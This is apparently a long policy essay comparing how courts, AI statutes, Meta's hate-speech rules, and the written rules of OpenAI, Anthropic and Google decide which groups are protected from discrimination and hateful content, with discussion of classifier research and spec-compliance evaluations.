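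*Deconstructing Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights*, from the University of Illinois Law Review, adds that citizenship can change too, yet state laws that disadvantage foreigners get strict scrutiny. The article argues for a broader idea of immutability that some judges have adopted, under which a trait counts if people can't change it or shouldn't have to because it is central to who they are. On detransition, it cites a survey in which 82.5% of those who had detransitioned gave at least one outside pressure, such as parents or stigma, as a reason, and only 2.4% gave doubts about their gender identity. The survey covered people who identified as transgender when they answered, so it provides little evidence about those who had permanently stopped identifying that way.

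The disagreement is largely about what immutability is for. Barrett's version makes sense if the aim is to stop governments from punishing people for accidents of birth, though religion is hard to explain under it. Religion fits easily if the aim is instead to protect whatever is central to a person's identity, but the test then becomes much looser, since many people would say that their politics is central to who they are.

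Barrett would also count only discrimination written into law. She argues that private prejudice is hard for judges to measure and gives them no reason to suspect lawmakers. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to laws against cross-dressing, which American cities began to pass in 1843, and to the recent expulsion of transgender people from the armed forces.

Political power is no easier to assess. Barrett describes one appeals court that considered whether transgender people had the support of major medical organisations and large law firms, and another that inferred powerlessness from how few of them hold public office. She would rather ask whether the law had shut a group out of politics altogether, as it did women before they could vote. Bagenstos and colleagues cite a tracker that counted 1,011 anti-transgender bills in 49 states in 2025. These were bills under consideration,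 so the figure indicates the extent of hostility but not how many became law.

The question arose again in *West Virginia v. B.P.J.*, which the Supreme Court (2026) decided together with a case from Idaho. Both states bar transgender girls from girls' school teams. B.P.J., a transgender teenager in West Virginia, argued that she had no unfair advantage because she had taken puberty blockers and never gone through male puberty. The majority held that the laws classify by biological sex, and that they pass intermediate scrutiny because safety and fair competition are important aims. It refused to require exceptions for individual athletes because comparing bodies one by one would be "an almost impossible task" for a judge. Sotomayor and two colleagues would have sent the case back for a lower court to determine whether B.P.J. had an advantage.

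The majority again left open how closely judges should review a law that openly singles out transgender people, giving the example of a mixed team that excludes all transgender pupils. Across the two cases, Barrett, Thomas and Samuel Alito have rejected special scrutiny for such laws, the three dissenters have supported it, and the other three justices have not taken a position. Federal appeals courts also disagree, so transgender people's constitutional protection can depend on where they live. Their protection at work applies nationwide, because the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII.

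A developer would find this list awkward to copy. A transgender user might be protected as an employee, unprotected as an athlete in West Virginia, and of uncertain status in most other dealings with the government. American judges also have a reason for restraint that a developer lacks. Barrett leaves hard choices to legislatures because she expects voters to correct bad laws eventually, but nobody can vote out the author of a chatbot's rules.

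### What AI statutes take from the lists

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems from exploiting certain vulnerabilities. The ban takes only age and disability from the usual lists, but adds a person's "specific social or economic situation", which covers people those lists miss, such as someone deep in debt. The drafters' notes to the Act give people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. But the ban applies only if the system materially distorts how someone behaves and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. It could cover a chatbot that talks a confused pensioner into emptying her savings account, but it would not cover one that keeps giving her curt, unhelpful answers because of her age.

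The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This list covers political dissenters as well as religious and sexual minorities. The ban protects them from software that tries to infer these characteristics, but it does not require chatbots to treat their opinions fairly.

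Colorado's legislators passed a broader law in 2024, then postponed its start in 2025 amid arguments over rewriting it. The 2024 text prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" based on a long list of traits, including some that federal employment law does not name, such as limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. The list ended with any other classification that state or federal law protects, so it could grow only when a new law protected another trait. The law covered "actual or perceived" traits, so a lender couldn't escape liability by showing that its software had mistaken a Sikh for a Muslim. It also exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, an exception to a rule that otherwise mostly protected majorities and minorities alike.

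The main duties in the Colorado text applied to systems that help make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. They generally did not cover chatbots that only give people information, provided that the chatbots had a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The legislators did not define such content for this purpose, so they left companies to decide whom the policy for an ordinary chatbot should protect.

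### Where the lists fit badly

OpenAI's example of a roommate advertisement shows what can happen when a developer applies a list of protected groups outside the field it was written for. The assistant deletes "no white people" from the advertisement but will write one that excludes parents. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate, so under that ruling the assistant is stricter about race than the Act. But a landlord who advertises a whole flat generally may not turn away families with children, and an assistant that treated his advertisement like the roommate's would be helping him break the law.

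Much of what chatbots do also falls outside the fields where the lists apply. Afghans have no claim under employment or housing law if an assistant tells a student that jirgas are backward. The treaties are broader and do name political opinion, but they bind states, so a dissenter usually can't use them to bring a claim against a private developer.

National lists differ, and they change slowly. India's constitution has explicitly banned caste discrimination since 1950. In 2013 the British Parliament told ministers to add caste to the Equality Act's definition of race, but in 2018 the government decided to leave the matter to the courts. A Dalit (a member of the lowest group in the caste hierarchy) who moves from Delhi to Leicester therefore loses explicit protection and has to argue that "race" includes caste. An AI developer could protect her in both cities immediately by adding caste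 to its own list.

Employers can usually see, or think they can see, who belongs to a group, but a chatbot often has only text. This matters less for symmetric rules, because a tester can audit them by swapping names, without knowing anything about real users. An asymmetric rule requires the system to find out which groups a user belongs to. If it asked, the company would hold records of its users' faiths and disabilities. It could instead guess from their writing, but it would make mistakes, and some people have good reason to hide that they belong to a group.

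Software can also create groups that legislators don't know about. Suppose a comment filter learns to delete posts in a regional slang. The writers may differ in race and religion and may never have thought of themselves as a group. They are discrete only in that the filter can identify them, but that is enough for it to silence them. The University of Illinois article makes a similar point about Tennessee, whose legislators described transgender minors precisely enough to ban a treatment for them. If a rule can single people out, it is odd to refuse them protection because their group is too vague.

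Legal lists have an advantage that a developer would find hard to match. They are public, people can challenge them, and the bodies that make them are accountable. Ames challenged a rule that judges had invented and won at the US Supreme Court. A ChatGPT user who objects to a rule gets no such hearing. Even when a statute is unpopular, journalists can quote its text, and voters can look up who supported it and vote against them at the next election.

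That is a good reason for a developer to treat the lists as a minimum and to explain publicly why it has added or left out a trait, but a weaker reason to follow them everywhere. Elected bodies answer to majorities, and some majorities leave a group off the list because they dislike it. In 2023, Uganda's parliament passed a law that punishes some homosexual acts with death. A chatbot that took its protected groups from national law would offer gay men less protection in Uganda than in countries where they are safer.

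## What do social media hate-speech rules show about ranking groups?

Well before AI assistants became popular, social media companies had to decide whom to protect in nearly every country at once. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has rewritten its rules many times since 2005. It rarely admits to ranking groups, but in effect it does so through the traits it lists as protected, the insults it allows and the posts its software looks for first.

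### Meta's present rule

As of November 2026, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans attacking people on the basis of ten protected characteristics: race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, disability and serious disease. The policy applies equally to every group defined by these characteristics, so it also bans attacking people for being men or white.

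Meta sorts attacks into two tiers and bans both, but not for every group. Tier 1 contains the worst attacks, such as comparing people to rats or bacteria, calling them terrorists or sexual predators, hoping they die, denying the Holocaust, and using slurs. Tier 2 contains calls to exclude people, insults about traits such as intelligence or honesty, and targeted swearing.

| Trait | Protection from Tier 1 attacks | Protection from Tier 2 attacks |
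|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, disability, serious disease | Yes | Yes |
| Sex, gender identity, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for some jobs and spaces, claims of mental illness, and swearing at a gender after a break-up |
| Being a refugee, migrant, immigrant or asylum seeker | Yes | No |
| Age | Only together with a listed trait | Only together with a listed trait |
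| Occupation | Some, together with a listed trait | Some, together with a listed trait |
| Political opinion | No | No |

A user may therefore write that a country should keep all migrants out, but not that it should keep all Muslims out. A user may also write "old people are useless" but not "old women are useless."

Meta also distinguishes people from concepts. A user may call Catholicism a fraud but may not call Catholics frauds. Meta prohibits attacks on a belief or institution only when they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination, for example during an election or after recent violence against the group. This allows criticism of any religion, although many believers will feel that an attack on their faith is an attack on them.

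Tier 1 does not cover attacks on "less than half of a group", or on people described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. These exceptions make sense for statements of fact, since some members of every large group have committed crimes, but they are badly suited to dehumanising language. Read literally, the rule excludes a post that calls a third of a religious group rats from Tier 1, though a moderator might still treat it as a Tier 2 insult.

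### White men and Black children

Meta's treatment of age is easier to understand in light of slides that Facebook had used to train its moderators, which the American news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. According to one slide, the company protected white men but not female drivers or Black children.

Facebook protected a group defined by two traits from hate speech only if both traits were on its list of protected traits. White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list. Black children and female drivers were not, because age and driving were missing from it.

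Facebook would have removed an attack on all Black people, but a user could avoid this by adding one word and attacking only Black children, who belong to the same protected group. Adding any other trait missing from Facebook's list of protected traits would have had the same effect. ProPublica reported that Facebook left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, who counted as a subgroup, but removed an activist's post saying that all white people are racist. The rule may have been meant to allow complaints about French waiters or Italian drivers, but it also allowed threats against such subgroups.

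According to *Scope Creep*, a history of platform rules by The Future of Free Speech, Facebook's first hate-speech provision, in 2005, mentioned only race and ethnicity. By 2011 the company listed nine traits. It later added gender identity, caste and immigration status, and in 2018 it sorted attacks into three tiers, since reduced to two. In 2020 it began to protect age and occupation when they appear alongside a listed trait. That largely fixed the problem in the slides, because an unlisted trait no longer cancelled the protection for a listed one.

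Facebook's written rules still protected white men as much as everyone else, but in December 2020 the Washington Post reported that the company had changed how it enforced them. Its software had regularly deleted slurs against white people while flagging harmless posts by people of colour. Facebook now prioritised finding hate speech against Black people over finding attacks on white people, men and Americans. It also wanted to get better at catching attacks on Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. A spokesperson said that hate speech against underrepresented communities can be the most harmful.

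Facebook kept a rule that protected all groups equally, but gave some groups priority when enforcing it. There was a good case for this, since equal enforcement had been failing the people who suffered most from abuse. But The Future of Free Speech objects that the change does not appear to account for differences between countries. Muslims are a majority in more than 40 countries, and Jews are a majority in Israel. Users also could not have learned about the new priorities by reading the policy.

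### Why the lists grew

Other platforms' lists of protected characteristics grew as well. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023), which also traces Facebook's history, examined eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. The average hate-speech policy named fewer than five protected characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. The platforms also banned more kinds of speech. None of the eight explicitly banned dehumanising language about protected groups in 2014, but five did in 2023. The number that banned slurs rose from none to four.

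YouTube listed 14 protected characteristics in 2023, one more than Facebook by the study's count. YouTube protected age on its own, as well as military veterans and victims of major events, neither of which Facebook listed. Facebook listed serious disease, which YouTube did not. The main characteristics were still much the same on both lists. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* found in 2020 that platforms had largely converged on traits such as race, religion, sexual orientation, gender and disability.

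Mchangama and colleagues suggest that part of the growth may come from what the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy". Once a platform protects one group, others ask for the same protection, and the platform can't easily refuse them without looking biased. This seems plausible, but the study records changes without testing their causes. Laws, advertisers and imitation may have mattered as much.

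Mchangama and colleagues think the platforms' rules have gone too far. They compare the rules with Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Many of the rules go well beyond that. The comparison is a little unfair, because a state can imprison people for breaking its laws, while a platform can only delete their posts or close their accounts. Still, most of the eight companies have publicly committed to respect international human rights standards.

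A longer list of protected groups did not always help the people on it. Facebook suspended the Black writer Ijeoma Oluo after she posted screenshots of racist messages and death threats she had received. In 2021 a TikTok tool for influencers flagged "Black lives matter" in a user's profile but accepted "I am a neo nazi". TikTok blamed a filter that ignored word order. These anecdotes don't show how often such mistakes happen.

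More systematic evidence comes from a review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which Mchangama and colleagues also cite, of Meta's conduct during the May 2021 conflict in Israel and Palestine. The review found that Meta wrongly removed Palestinian posts and, per user, over-enforced its rules more on Arabic than on Hebrew content. One likely reason is that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The same policy covered both groups, so the difference probably came from the tools.

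### The exceptions of January 2025

Meta loosened its hate-speech rules on 7 January 2025. It now allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, but still bans the same claim about a race or religion. Users may argue for limits on women's work as soldiers, police officers or teachers, and for the same limits on gay people if the argument is based on religious beliefs. They may also call for excluding people from toilets, sports and some other spaces because of their sex or gender.

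Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* reports the company's reasons for the policies. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, thought it wrong that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg also considered the restrictions on immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

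EFF, an American digital rights group, had criticised Meta for years for removing too much, but it objected to the looser rules because the new freedom was selective and mostly helped people attack LGBTQ+ users. Meta had also over-removed posts about abortion, for example, and posts with the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr". Ellery Biddle of Meedan, a non-profit that works on online information, told Axios that harassment drives people to silence themselves or leave. If so, looser rules could reduce the range of people who speak.

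Some of the criticism of Meta's rules overstates what they allow today. Schneider says Meta allows comparisons of Black people to farm equipment, but the current policy lists that comparison as a banned stereotype. Axios reported that users could call ethnic groups "filth", but Tier 2 of the policy now bans insults about dirtiness.

EFF's main objection is harder to answer. The exception for mental illness also lets users call heterosexual people ill, but hardly anyone does, so in practice it removes protection from gay and transgender people. Kaplan's argument doesn't explain why Meta made this exception for sexual orientation and gender but not for religion, which politicians also argue about on television.

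### Two posts about migrants

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on individual posts. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post, but its broader recommendations are not binding. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove two posts made before the June 2024 European elections.

In the first, the Polish far-right alliance Confederation warned voters that the prime minister would bring them a "murzyn" from the European Union's migration pact. Meta did not treat this word for a Black person as a slur, because it had once been neutral and resembled other words that a filter might delete by mistake. The majority disagreed, relying on Polish dictionaries, the Polish Language Council and Black-led groups in Poland, and giving particular weight to how the people a word describes see it. The minority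 accepted that the word was offensive, but wanted clearer evidence that it inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, as Meta's definition requires.

The second post, from Germany, said that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Calling immigrants sexual predators is a Tier 1 attack, so the outcome depended on whether the post referred to at least half of them. Meta's internal guidance was to leave a post up if this was unclear. The majority wanted the opposite default, under which users would have to write "some immigrants" if they meant only some. The minority thought this would unduly burden people discussing crime and immigration. Ordinary language doesn't settle the matter, because people make general statements that are true of only a minority of a group, such as that mosquitoes carry malaria.

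Members also disagreed about how much harm a post must do before Meta may delete it. They applied a legal proportionality test, which asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, serves that aim, is the least restrictive way to achieve it, and does more good than harm. The majority argued that slurs and false generalisations do harm as they accumulate, even if no single post incites violence, and that waiting until violence was imminent would be too late. The minority replied that cumulative harm is too loose an idea to show that a particular post causes any harm, and that voters should be able to see what parties say.

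The majority's evidence was indirect. Vigilantes in Poland had used social media to organise patrols against foreigners, and Polish police had recorded 893 hate crimes in 2023, but nobody traced any attack to either post. The minority was right about this gap, though its standard would leave most slurs online. The majority also mentioned a milder remedy, which is to warn users that a post might break the rules. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users who received this warning from Meta deleted the post themselves more than 20% of the time.

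On the same day, a majority of the Board let Meta leave up two videos that criticised transgender people's use of a women's toilet and participation in girls' sport. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism", which many transgender people find insulting, from its policy. In November 2026, the policy still contained the word. It also still had the exception for claims about less than half of a group, and didn't require users to write "some". Meta does not publish its guidance to moderators, so users can't check which default they now follow.

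### What software does with a definition

In early 2021 Facebook was removing more than 30 million pieces of hate speech a quarter. That would be impossible without classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories. Classifiers often learn from posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Whoever writes the labelling instructions has to decide whether attacks on men or white people count as hateful.

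Researchers differ on whether attacks on dominant groups count as hate speech. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, compared six widely used English datasets. Two exclude dominant groups as targets of hate speech, two include them, and two do not specify. They then trained language models on each dataset and tested whether the models followed its definition, using simple sentences that included attacks on men and white people.

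Models trained on hate-speech datasets often don't follow the datasets' rules about which groups count as targets. One dataset excludes white people as targets, but models trained on it flagged attacks on them anyway. About two thirds of its training examples with the word "white" were labelled hateful, many of them because they claimed that white people were superior, so the models may have learned to react to the word. Another dataset includes men as targets, but models trained on it missed attacks on men. Most of its examples that mention men were labelled harmless, and the labels were inconsistent about whether "men are trash" is hateful. A company could therefore choose a rule that protects only some groups and unknowingly get a filter that protects the others too, or the reverse.

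A company can put its definition of hate speech into a language model's instructions instead of training a new classifier. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the traits attacked and any exceptions. They then combined most of these elements into new definitions, which they gave to three small models. The effects were inconsistent. On one test, Llama 3 scored about 85 out of 100 with no definition and 77 with the definition the test's designers had used. Flan-T5 rose from 72 to 76 with the best of the new definitions. The test may have been in Llama 3's training data, and all three models are now old.

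In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models built for quick, cheap decisions. Adding a dataset's definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. Across 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the human labels in eight, reduced it in eight and had no clear effect in twelve. This part of the study left out the large commercial models, which may follow definitions better. The labels do not always follow the definition either, so a model can be marked wrong for applying it correctly.

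Paschalides and colleagues also found that the cheap models were much better at identifying which group a text was about than at classifying the kind of attack, such as a threat or a dehumanising comparison. Some kinds of attack were rare in the data, which may explain part of the gap. But a system like Meta's has to classify the attack correctly, because an immigrant's protection depends on whether an insult belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

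### What applies to AI assistants

When a website uses an assistant to judge whether a comment is hateful, the assistant does a moderator's job and can make the same mistakes. Its position is different when a user asks it to write something.

An assistant that refuses to write a slur doesn't delete anyone's speech, and the Polish party could still have made its own meme. The Board minority's worry about hiding a party's views from voters is therefore weaker here, though a party that gets worse help than its rivals is still at a disadvantage. But the assistant could have written the same attack on the migration pact without the slur, and the Board's majority accepted that Meta's rules would have allowed such a post.

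Meta's exceptions are also a poor guide to what an assistant should say, because Kaplan's argument is about letting people use a forum. Even if he is right that Meta should tolerate a user who calls gay people mentally ill, an assistant that told a gay teenager the same thing would be making a false claim itself. A request for a speech against transgender athletes in girls' sport falls between these cases, because the words will be the user's and legislatures and courts are debating the subject.

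An assistant can handle some problems more easily than a platform can. It sees a draft before anyone else does, so it can ask what the user means or suggest writing "some immigrants" instead. If the user insists on writing that most immigrants are rapists, it can object that this is false, without needing a rule about what share of a group a claim covers. A platform that tried to check every such claim would have to review millions of posts.

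On the other hand, an assistant has less information about where its words will go. Meta can see that a page belongs to a political party and that 170,000 people have viewed a post, while an assistant may have only a request for a slogan. Meta's exception for attacks on beliefs is therefore hard to copy, because it depends on whether there has been recent violence or an election is near. But the argument about cumulative harm may be stronger for an assistant, which can write a thousand versions of an insult for one user in an afternoon.

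Based on the 2017 slides, a developer can test any assistant by asking it for the same insult about Black people, Black children and Black bus drivers. If it refuses only the first request, it has the same flaw as Facebook's old rule.

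## How do AI companies' written rules decide who is protected?

Meta's rules on whom its users may not insult list ten protected characteristics, two tiers of attack and several exceptions. OpenAI's rules for its assistant cover much the same subject in two short paragraphs and a few examples. The assistant must not generate hateful content against protected groups, which OpenAI lists as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." Hateful content includes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people. The assistant may still quote hateful content for criticism or teaching. For example, if a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of its harm, the assistant may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s as long as it explains what is wrong with it.

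### From a default to a hard rule

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in May 2024, put "discourage hate" among the default behaviours, alongside expressing uncertainty and respecting length limits, rather than making it a firm ban. By February 2025, OpenAI had a separate ban on hateful content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this ban among the "platform" rules, OpenAI's name at the time for its hard rules.

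OpenAI's list of groups was the same in October 2025 as in February, although the company had renamed the top level of authority "root" in between. OpenAI mentioned no change to the list when it announced its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions.

### What a user can switch off

OpenAI now ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The hard rules are in the first two levels. An explicit instruction overrides a user-level rule, and even a hint can override a guideline, such as one about tone.

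OpenAI's ban on hateful content is a root rule, which users can't override, but its rule against abusing individuals is a user-level one, which they can. In OpenAI's example, a man who describes himself as a short, balding professor of computer science asks the assistant to roast him, and it should joke about his height and hairline. If he had said he was gay and used a wheelchair, and asked for jokes about that, the root rule would have applied, and it has no exception for consent. A disabled comedian might therefore get less help with her act than a bald one. OpenAI may not have had much choice, because an assistant can't check whether the person asking for jokes about wheelchairs uses one.

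The list does not include political opinion. If a user asks for a savage poem about monarchists or libertarians, the root ban will not stop the assistant from writing it unless the model decides that "etc." includes them. OpenAI does promise to allow discussion of unpopular political views. In February 2025, it adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

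Dissenters also benefit from OpenAI's rule on taking an objective point of view, under which the assistant describes the main positions in a dispute without favouring one. This is a user-level rule, meaning that businesses and users can override it, but OpenAI wants them to do so only by explicit instruction, so that any change in the assistant's factual stance is visible. If a woman mentions her mosque while asking about an election, for example, the assistant should not tailor the facts to what it supposes Muslims believe. But a business can switch the rule off for its own product, and a user can switch it off to get a one-sided attack on someone else's politics. Religious believers, by contrast, have a protection that other users can't remove.

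Another root rule, which forbids the assistant to praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, can work against dissenters. When a user says he is thinking of joining ISIS because it defends traditions, OpenAI's approved answer mentions that the United States, the United Nations and the European Union have designated the group a terrorist organisation. That designation is uncontroversial for ISIS, but some governments also call peaceful opponents terrorists. The words "that promote violence" should protect those opponents if the model checks what a movement does instead of simply accepting the government's label.

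### What "etc." leaves to the model

OpenAI's list names five traits, half as many as Meta's, and ends with "etc." It leaves out caste, nationality, age, serious disease and immigration status, among others, so the model has to decide whether "etc." covers them. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, but these five traits are not obviously of one kind. For example, people are born with a race but can convert to a religion. If the common feature is ancestry or something else a person can't help, caste belongs on the list and politics doesn't. If it is whatever people build their lives around, there is a good case for including politics.

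In OpenAI's examples, the assistant should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, so religion, like race, gets symmetric protection. It should agree to write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, is outdated and harmful. The approved paragraph ends with a statement that it criticises the practice and doesn't condemn any religion or group. So OpenAI, like Meta, distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on what they do or believe.

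None of the examples deals with a Dalit or a refugee. A model trained on a lot of text about caste would probably refuse to insult a Dalit, but she can't know this in advance, and the answer could change with the next model or even the next conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI said it intended the section containing the ban to cover every reason for which its models should refuse, but a list that ends in "etc." can't cover them all.

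### White people and parents

When OpenAI's assistant removes "no white people" from an advertisement for a Brooklyn roommate, it says the words would be discriminatory. Excluding parents is also discriminatory in the ordinary sense of the word, but OpenAI treats that request under its user-level rule on abuse. It wants the assistant to comply and would count a refusal as a violation.

OpenAI accepts one of these exclusions and rejects the other, but the Fair Housing Act treats them alike. A single sentence of the Act forbids advertisements for the sale or rental of a dwelling that state a preference based on race or familial status. The appeals court that exempted roommates in 2012 read "dwelling" to mean an independent home, not a room in a shared one, so under its reading the Act allows both advertisements. The court's rulings bind only federal courts in the western states, and a New York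 judge could decide that the Act forbids both, at least if "no parents" means no one with children under 18 living with them.

OpenAI's distinction can still be defended. Someone who doesn't want to live with a toddler may be worried about noise and sleep, and people looking for roommates routinely state preferences about diet, politics or tidiness. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for excluding people of a particular race, so a company may reasonably decide that its assistant should refuse to help with racial exclusion even where it is legal. This defence fails for a landlord letting a whole flat, because the landlord won't be living with the tenants.

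### How Anthropic and Google do it

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a set of short principles that Claude used during training to choose between possible answers. Some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One favoured the answer that was least racist and sexist and discriminated least by language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, property, birth or other status. Anthropic's list of protected groups therefore included political dissenters, whom OpenAI has never named on its own list.

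The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long essay about Claude's character and does not list protected groups. When a request might do harm, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh many values, including equal treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups, and political and religious freedom. Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but leaves hateful speech to Claude's judgment. It compares Claude to a professional who would refuse to write racist jokes even if asked politely.

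Under the heading of pluralism, Anthropic wants Claude to be something that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Claude should help people on their own terms, take seriously those who would object to what it does, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information in neutral words and not volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. These commitments cover people whom no list of protected groups would mention, such as vegans or the members of a sect of 300. But they are so vague that such people would struggle to prove Claude had broken them.

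Anthropic still uses a list in its usage policy, which binds customers and forbids promoting discrimination based on attributes such as race, religion and sexual orientation, "or any other identifying trait".

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app take a third approach, relying on the law to define who is protected. Gemini should not produce statements that dehumanise people, or call for discrimination against them, on the basis of a "legally protected characteristic". This saves Google from writing a list, but it makes protection depend on whose law applies, and the laws of Washington, D.C., and Uganda differ greatly on who is protected.

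| Policy | Whom it names | Political opinion | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Groups defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." | Not named | Short open list |
| Anthropic, 2023 constitution | People distinguished by race, sex, language, religion, origin, property, birth or other status | Named | Longer open list |
| Anthropic, 2026 constitution | "Vulnerable groups", without listing them | Political freedom is one value to weigh | Judgment |
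| Google, Gemini guidelines | Whomever the law protects | Depends on the law | Reference to law |

### List or judgment?

OpenAI defends detailed written rules, arguing that if a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make every decision itself and people would have nothing specific to argue about. With a public rule, users can tell whether a bad answer is a mistake or what the company intended, and the company has to change the text openly when it changes its mind. OpenAI thinks a smarter model would still need such rules, because intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. Rules also make similar requests more likely to get similar answers when the model knows little about its user.

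Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of, but objects that they can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It also worries about what a model learns from them. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. This is a plausible conjecture. A list of protected groups could go wrong similarly if a model learned to avoid mentioning those groups and became useless to a Muslim who wanted to discuss Islam.

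Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* suggests questions for deciding what to write down, including whether it would make the company easier for outsiders to evaluate, whether it would help society converge on a good standard, and whether developers can train the behaviour without bad side effects. A list of protected groups makes evaluation easier because a tester can check each entry, but it does less to help society converge if every company writes a different list. Whether developers can train the behaviour has to be tested, and the hate-speech classifiers that ignored their own definitions show that a model may not follow the list.

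A model's judgment comes largely from text that other people wrote and from raters who may share those writers' prejudices, so it is likely to be worst for groups that most writers despise or have never heard of. A rule that names Roma people in Europe, for example, might protect them better than a model's sense of who is vulnerable. But employees who forget a small group when writing a list may also forget it when testing the model's judgment. It seems sensible to use a list as a minimum and judgment to extend it, which is roughly what OpenAI's "etc." does. OpenAI compares its policy to a constitution with case law, but this part of the policy has very few cases so far. Publishing what it decides about caste, immigration status and other disputed traits would make the "etc." more useful.

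### Do the models follow the rules?

A written protection does little if the model ignores it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three sets of published rules: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022. They divided the rules into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write test requests, keeping 20 per statement. Models also judged whether the answers complied. In the main test, a company's own model both answered and judged, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules by its maker's standards.

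None of the three companies managed this consistently. Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was relatively bad at avoiding political manipulation, but that OpenAI's models were better than others at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without preaching.

Ahmed and colleagues chose requests that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't mean that Claude breaks its rules in a fifth of ordinary conversations. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company had different rules to follow, and Google's predated Gemini. GPT-4.1's own answers helped determine which requests went into the test, which may have made the test harder for OpenAI. All the models are now old, and Anthropic has replaced the constitution.

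The judges also made mistakes. They failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, because OpenAI tells its assistant to give only generic safety advice when someone is in danger. A judge that applies rules this literally might also fail an answer that quotes a slur to explain its history, although OpenAI allows this.

The study includes tests for each statement taken from the Spec, but its discussion focuses on refusals and imminent harm, with little about protected groups. Twenty requests for the hateful-content rule, spread evenly over the five listed traits, would give each trait four and leave none for caste or anything else under "etc." A model could therefore get a perfect score on that rule while protecting Jews reliably and Sikhs hardly at all.

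In March 2026, OpenAI also released its own tests, Model Spec Evals, which use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but says a little of this comes from judging old models by rules that didn't exist when it trained them. Making the tests public is useful, but they share SpecEval's limitation, because a few scenarios per rule can't show whether the rule works equally well for different groups. OpenAI also charts its results by section of the Spec, and the section that bans hateful content also covers bombs and self-harm. A model could therefore raise its score in that section by getting better at refusing to help with explosives, without treating any minority better.

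## Should unpopular beliefs be protected as identities are?

OpenAI's ban on hateful content covers Methodists but doesn't clearly cover monarchists. Both groups are defined by their beliefs, and some monarchists have held their views longer than some Methodists have held theirs.

### Reasons to treat beliefs differently

One argument against this protection is that people can change their beliefs. A socialist who is tired of abuse can become a liberal, whereas a Black man can't escape racism by changing his mind. The political philosopher Brian Barry makes a related argument in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He argues that someone whose disability prevents him from driving lacks an opportunity that other people have, while someone whose religion forbids driving has the opportunity and turns it down. Barry concludes that believers should generally bear the disadvantages that result from their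 own beliefs.

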